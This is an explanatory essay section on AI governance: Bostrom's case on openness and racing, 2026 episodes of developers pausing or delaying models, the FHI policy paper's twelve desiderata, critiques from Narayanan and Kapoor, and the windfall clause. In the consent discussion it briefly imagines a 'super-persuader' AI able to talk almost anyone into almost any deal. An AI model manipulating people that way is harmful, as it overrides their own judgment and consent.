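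### Present people and future people

Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend life, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the risk of disaster by roughly one percentage point. If future generations count equally, a much smaller reduction in risk could justify the delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

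Bostrom (2017) adds that a close race is easier to defend if the interests of people alive today come first. A future civilisation could have such vast resources that a person would gain far more by going from nothing to a small share than from a small share to a large one. Such a person might accept more danger for a better chance that the benefits spread widely. If the priority is instead to reduce existential risk, Bostrom thinks a closer race is bad for both the control problem and the political problem.

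Nine years later, Bostrom worked out the present-people standard in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it at once gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

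When developers can wait for safety to improve, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually no more than a few years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. For many parameter values, he recommends building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This makes openness harder to defend even on the basis of present people's interests. They may benefit from faster progress, but they also need a developer that is able to pause before full deployment, and a close race could make that impossible.

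The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work, so his result can't settle how fast the world should develop AI. It mostly shows how much the answer depends on excluding future generations.

### What to share, and when

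Bostrom's conclusions differ by the kind of openness:

| Kind of openness | Main benefit | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful techniques spread faster | A closer race in the final stages | Good in the near term, potentially harmful later |
| Data | Similar to science and code | The same, plus loss of privacy | Similar to science and code |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | More people can work on control | Accidental disclosure of other technical details | Good |
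| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | A more intense race | Mixed |
| Values, goals and governance | More trust, and more support for projects with widely shared aims | Little | Generally good |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, accepted most of this but wanted finer distinctions between kinds of technical information. Krakovna argued that papers and data are less dangerous than code because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them. Krakovna also suggested that developers might publish the code that defines a system's objective without the code that pursues it, so that the public could judge the objective. This proposal suits systems with an explicitly written objective better than today's language models, which acquire much of their behaviour through training.

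Science and code that a developer publishes long before superintelligence will probably have spread by the final stages anyway, so early openness may do little to tighten the race. A developer could start open and close later, but then its openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for being open. A promise that the developer can't withdraw would be credible, but it would also require sharing when sharing is most dangerous.

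OpenAI soon faced this dilemma. In January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and did not require OpenAI to share its science. Its early openness was therefore not a promise to share later technology. OpenAI made the email public in 2024.

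OpenAI announced the change publicly in its 2018 Charter. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to Bostrom's own division, but the similarity is not evidence that he influenced OpenAI. Sutskever's email came three months before Bostrom finished the first version of his paper, so people at OpenAI were already thinking along these lines.

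### Pausing in 2026

Some developers now release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run. This differs from Bostrom's "openness", because a developer can release the weights and still keep its training code and methods secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models trail the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out in November. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

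If the leading developer stopped for six months, as in Bostrom's example, and the others continued at this pace, a model that anyone can download would probably overtake the leader's. The real gap may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. The figures also don't show that openness made the race close. Showing that would require a comparison with a more secretive world, and companies that keep their best models private are also close to one another.

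Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, explaining in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. This is essentially Bostrom's argument about pausing, which a leading developer has now applied to its own conduct.

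It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" and because a company has commercial reasons to avoid a binding promise to stop. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to implement some security measures alone. The new policy still includes commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident its competitors are taking similar precautions.

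Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model on its own. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs, while another thought that a false claim this public would provoke a whistleblower.

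The delay may have slowed Anthropic only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

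The episode shows that a developer with close rivals can still choose a limited delay. It provides little evidence about Bostrom's harder case, in which a developer pauses work on an almost finished superintelligence for six months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, keeping research secret would not provide enough time either, and the countries involved would probably need to agree to slow down together.

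## The policy paper: what superintelligence should change for any political view

Companies or countries that wanted to slow down together would have to agree on what they were trying to achieve, and people with different politics want different things. In "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI", Bostrom and colleagues try to address this problem without saying which political goals are right. They argue that superintelligence would give people of many political views reason to shift their priorities in the same directions.

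### The vector field method

Suppose someone gives economic equality a certain weight today. Bostrom and colleagues look for a function f that turns this weight into the one the person should give equality in the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, so a socialist and a libertarian would both care more about equality than before but still disagree about how much it matters. A more complicated f might change what people mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality would stop mattering and others would matter more.

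In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way superintelligence should move someone who holds that position.

Political philosophers more often defend one moral theory, or assume one and work out what follows from it. The vector field approach does not require choosing a theory, but it is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had different implications for every ideology, f would be just a "lookup table", and philosophers would still have to go through the theories one at a time.

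Bostrom and colleagues leave out patterns that would be bad for everyone. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general policy of attacking more.

### The twelve desiderata

The paper derives twelve desiderata from the special circumstances and groups them under four headings.

| Heading | Special circumstance | What should get more weight |
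|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Vast gains in wealth and health become possible | *Expeditious progress*: reaching safe superintelligence, and spreading its benefits soon |
| Efficiency | AI could destroy humanity | *AI safety*: affordable methods of control, and conditions that encourage their use |
| Efficiency | Failures to cooperate could be catastrophic | *Conditional stabilization*: drastic measures, if nothing less would prevent catastrophe |
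| Efficiency | Change is too fast for existing institutions | *Non-turbulence*: avoiding chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone is exposed to the risk | *Universal benefit*: a share of the gains for everyone |
| Allocation | Resources become extremely plentiful | *Epsilon-magnanimity*: a small share for widely acceptable values |
| Allocation | Wealth and power may change hands, and nobody knows who will gain | *Continuity*: limiting upheaval and concentration |
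| Population | Software may be able to suffer, in huge numbers | *Mind crime prevention*: avoiding the mistreatment of digital minds |
| Population | Digital minds can multiply very quickly | *Population policy*: coordinated choices about creating new beings |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | *First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding* |
| Process | Events move unusually fast | *Speed and decisiveness*, or the ability to slow events down |
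| Process | Familiar norms may stop working | *Adaptability*: revising rules and principles to fit |

Many of the paper's desiderata would apply to any sudden technological revolution. Someone who foresaw the factory system in 1750 would also have had reason to worry about turbulence, concentrated wealth and outdated laws. The two about population depend much more on features specific to AI.

### A share for everyone

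Bostrom and colleagues argue for universal benefit using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could cause human extinction, its developers expose her to that risk without asking her. The paper concludes that, in fairness, she is entitled to a share of the benefits if things go well. Under its broader "Risk Compensation Principle", policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, especially when the harm would kill them and so could not be compensated afterwards. The paper warns against applying the principle too strictly, because an inventor who pays for every risk to others but earns nothing from an invention's wider benefits may have too little reason to invent.

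This argument persuades only people who care about fairness. For everyone else, the paper has an argument from self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor, so most people would gain from an insurance-like scheme that shares the winnings. The self-interest argument weakens as the likely winners emerge, because they have less need of insurance. Neither argument gives the girl any say in whether developers should take the risk.

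Epsilon-magnanimity takes its name from the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It concerns values that a limited amount of money could largely satisfy, and that people oppose mainly because of the cost. The paper's example is a guaranteed income. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion, almost four times the world's output in 2017. For this to be only 5 per cent of output, the world economy would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times its 2017 size at market exchange rates, or about 50 times after adjusting for price differences between countries.

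Growth on this scale takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, a pace at which six doublings would take about 210 years. Hanson has suggested that the economy could double every year, or even every month, after human-level machine intelligence arrives. The same 5 per cent of the 2017 economy would have given each person only about $530 a year.

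In such a rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters much more than how generous they are. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a planner who cares a little about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor, because it makes meat cheaper, but discourages it once the country is rich enough. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it, however rich the country became. The priority is therefore to keep concern from falling to zero, either by giving many different people some influence over the future or by making sure that any dominant power is at least slightly generous.

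Abundance does not help when people want incompatible things. A larger budget cannot satisfy two religious groups that each want to govern the same city, and someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours gains nothing if everybody becomes richer. The desideratum covers only values that face little direct opposition, so it excludes many of the disputes that make politics difficult.

### Emergency powers

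Conditional stabilization is the most controversial item on the list. Superintelligence might make possible a cheap doomsday weapon, a more extreme version of the engineered microorganism in the openness paper. Preventing its use might require a singleton, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues recommend such measures only if a catastrophe would otherwise follow.

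But someone must already be able to impose the measures when the emergency arrives, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this could be a reason to favour paths on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. That actor might use its power without an emergency, or misjudge whether there was one. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that automated surveillance could allow a regime to survive without public support and take more of a country's wealth, but they do not explain how to create the emergency power while avoiding this danger.

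The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against powers like these in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, the more it acts on predicted harms, restricts people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal government. Worldwide surveillance to stop a weapon nobody has built could easily do all three.

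Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks. Governments can defend against biological weapons, for instance, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is a good answer as long as attackers need materials or equipment that someone can control, but not in the policy paper's extreme case, where a weapon is so cheap and easy to make that no such controls are possible. How much preparation conditional stabilization deserves therefore depends on how likely such a weapon is, and the paper gives no estimate.

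### Digital minds and the vote

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for computation that is wrong in itself, for example because it creates a mind that suffers. Bostrom and colleagues give four reasons people might commit it without noticing. Lawmakers have no experience of protecting software. A digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress with. It may be unclear what would harm it, since some treatment that would hurt an animal might not hurt a mind built differently. And developers could create such minds cheaply in enormous numbers, perhaps by accident, because training can already involve many versions of an AI agent.

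Rapid copying causes problems even if nobody mistreats the copies. Many rich countries support children whose parents can't provide for them, but no state could promise this to digital beings if each could create a million descendants in an afternoon. Without limits on reproduction, competition could push incomes down to subsistence level, with new minds working as hard as possible until they were no longer worth their running costs. The paper supports limits, and suggests that anyone who creates a mind might first have to set aside enough money for it to live well.

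Voting is harder. In a country with 50 million human voters, one digital citizen who made a copy, and whose copies all kept doing the same, would outnumber the humans after 26 rounds. If the copies shared the original's opinions, that citizen would in effect control elections. Bostrom and colleagues describe three options for a democracy:

- deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds equivalent to human beings;
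- restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote;
- let political power go to those most able and willing to pay for copies.

One version of the first option would make votes hereditary. A voter who created a new person, by copying or by having a child, would share a single vote with that person, so no family could gain voting power by multiplying. Hanson has proposed giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers. This would remove the advantage of making many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds that could pay for faster computers.

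The trilemma is a problem for people who believe that some software could be a person. People who are certain it could not can choose the first option without giving anything up, because in their view no person loses a vote. They may still need a population policy, because capable digital minds might, as the paper points out, win the vote through political influence rather than moral argument.

### Would everyone accept the shifts?

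Bostrom and colleagues claim only to be "somewhat neutral" among common moral views, ideologies and the interests of influential actors. Some of their desiderata come close to neutrality, but others are much less neutral. Technical understanding in government is among the more neutral ones, since it is hard to think of a major ideology whose supporters would want less of it as AI became more powerful.

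The result for moral status depends on the form of f. If f adds a fixed amount, someone who gives software no moral weight should start giving it some. But the paper's reasons, such as the huge number of possible victims, work more like multiplication, which leaves a weight of zero at zero. They should therefore move someone who thinks there is a small chance that software can suffer, but not someone who is sure that it can't.

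People who reject world government might even move the opposite way. They could accept that AI makes global catastrophe more likely, but also conclude from the paper's warning about surveillance that AI would make a world tyranny much harder to overthrow. If they fear tyranny more than catastrophe, the same circumstances give them a stronger reason to oppose a singleton. Similarly, people who think humanity should never build superintelligence see its greater power as a reason to stop. They can support AI safety, but not expeditious progress, which includes eventually building superintelligence.

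Continuity favors the rich over the poor. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, poor people could expect to gain at the expense of the rich. They reply that people who want redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality rather than a few poor people trading places with the rich. That is probably true, but a poor person acting from self-interest could still reasonably prefer upheaval.

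Speed is also in tension with democracy. The paper favours being able to change constitutions quickly and "impose global governance arrangements" much faster than countries negotiate treaties. This would leave people little time to debate the arrangements or refuse them. The paper also allows for slowing AI down until normal institutions can keep up, which would reduce the tension but delay the benefits sought under its goal of expeditious progress.

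Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent and participation. They imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that a person's consent might then count only if a trusted AI adviser helped them. They also suggest that participation might become less useful if AI could learn what people want without asking them to vote. They do not conclude that either norm should be abandoned. They write that some norms may need more protection than usual, while others may need to be revised or abandoned.

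But adaptability only calls for governments to reconsider the norm of participation, without specifying whether to give it more weight or less. Someone who used the twelve desiderata as a checklist would give a government credit for being fast, expert and decisive, but would have no separate item for whether the public had agreed to its plans. The paper does argue that individuals should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, which limits what such a government could do to them but gives them no say in its decisions.

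The authors defend the paper partly by saying that its list is incomplete and that any real policy must include other values. This is a fair reply to complaints about omissions, but it does not help when the same circumstances push two ideologies in opposite directions, or when two desiderata conflict, because the paper gives no weights for choosing between them.

### If AI turns out to be a normal technology

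In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the policy paper's premise. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar delays will limit AI's effects even if AI research speeds up enormously, so fast progress in the laboratory does not by itself prove them wrong.

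Kapoor and Narayanan also think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly and their dismissal of superintelligence. Slow adoption is less reassuring about weapons because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

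Bostrom and colleagues only assumed superintelligence, but governments have to act before they know whether the assumption is true. The function f describes what to do in the special circumstances but doesn't cover what to do if there is a one in five chance of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gap matters because some policies help in one future and do harm in the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate power and leave many products sharing the same weaknesses.

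They recommend policies that people with many different values can accept and that at least do no harm if their main assumptions are wrong. The vector field has an aim similar to the first requirement but doesn't include the second. Technical expertise in government, research on risks and a stronger social safety net would meet both requirements. Preparing one actor to take control of the world in an emergency would fail the second, and probably the first.

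### The windfall clause

One concrete proposal with a documented link to the policy paper is the windfall clause, a firm's advance pledge to give away part of its profits if AI makes them extraordinarily large. Bostrom had already suggested the idea in *Superintelligence*, with shareholders receiving profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. Cullen O'Keefe, who later led the work on the clause, said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that people at FHI had liked the idea for a while but had not pursued it because of legal uncertainties.

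O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, quote the policy paper at length on turbulence and cite it on lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Dafoe and Flynn co-wrote both works, so this shows continuity within FHI more than influence outside it. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object to a future in which a few firms collect the profits after humanity at large has borne the risk. The same reasoning underlies universal benefit. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds a reason unrelated to risk: generative AI gets much of its value from training data that people produced over centuries.

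In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the pledge works like an income tax. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output. A firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

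Divided among 7.6 billion people, that is $64 each, far less than $40,000. Under the same rules, a firm would have to earn about 16 per cent of world output before it owed 5 per cent of world output, the share in the policy paper's income example. The clause could therefore pay for something like epsilon-magnanimity only if one or a few firms came to dominate an enormously larger economy.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than relying on a pledge. But they note that a pledge needs only the agreement of individual firms, and that pledged money can easily go abroad, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. They also worry that firms would find ways around their pledges.

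Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put the clause into the 2013 race model. They cite that model and O'Keefe's work but not the policy paper, so their connection to it is indirect. If the winner must give away a share τ of the prize, winning and losing become more alike, and there is less reason to cut safety. How much less depends on what firms think of the causes that get the money. Let d be 0 if a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause then lowers enmity from e to

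e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If two firms know each other's capabilities, with enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 per cent. If each pledges half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk to 13 per cent. If they pledge everything, enmity disappears and both take full precautions. Firms that don't yet know who is ahead gain from pledging everything as long as d is below about 0.42, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the lost profit. With five firms, the race without a clause is so dangerous that the limit rises to 0.67, and they would pledge everything even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away.

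A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want the clause. If the leader would otherwise take half of full precautions and d is 0.2, a pledge of 56 per cent is enough to make full safety its best choice, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon an earlier pledge altogether after learning their positions, though the leader might try to negotiate a smaller one.

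These results hold only if every competitor signs and the winner pays. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once everyone has joined, which meets the first condition if no important developer refuses. The second condition is harder to meet because, as they note, a firm with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a concern in the FHI papers, there might be no court able to make the winner pay.
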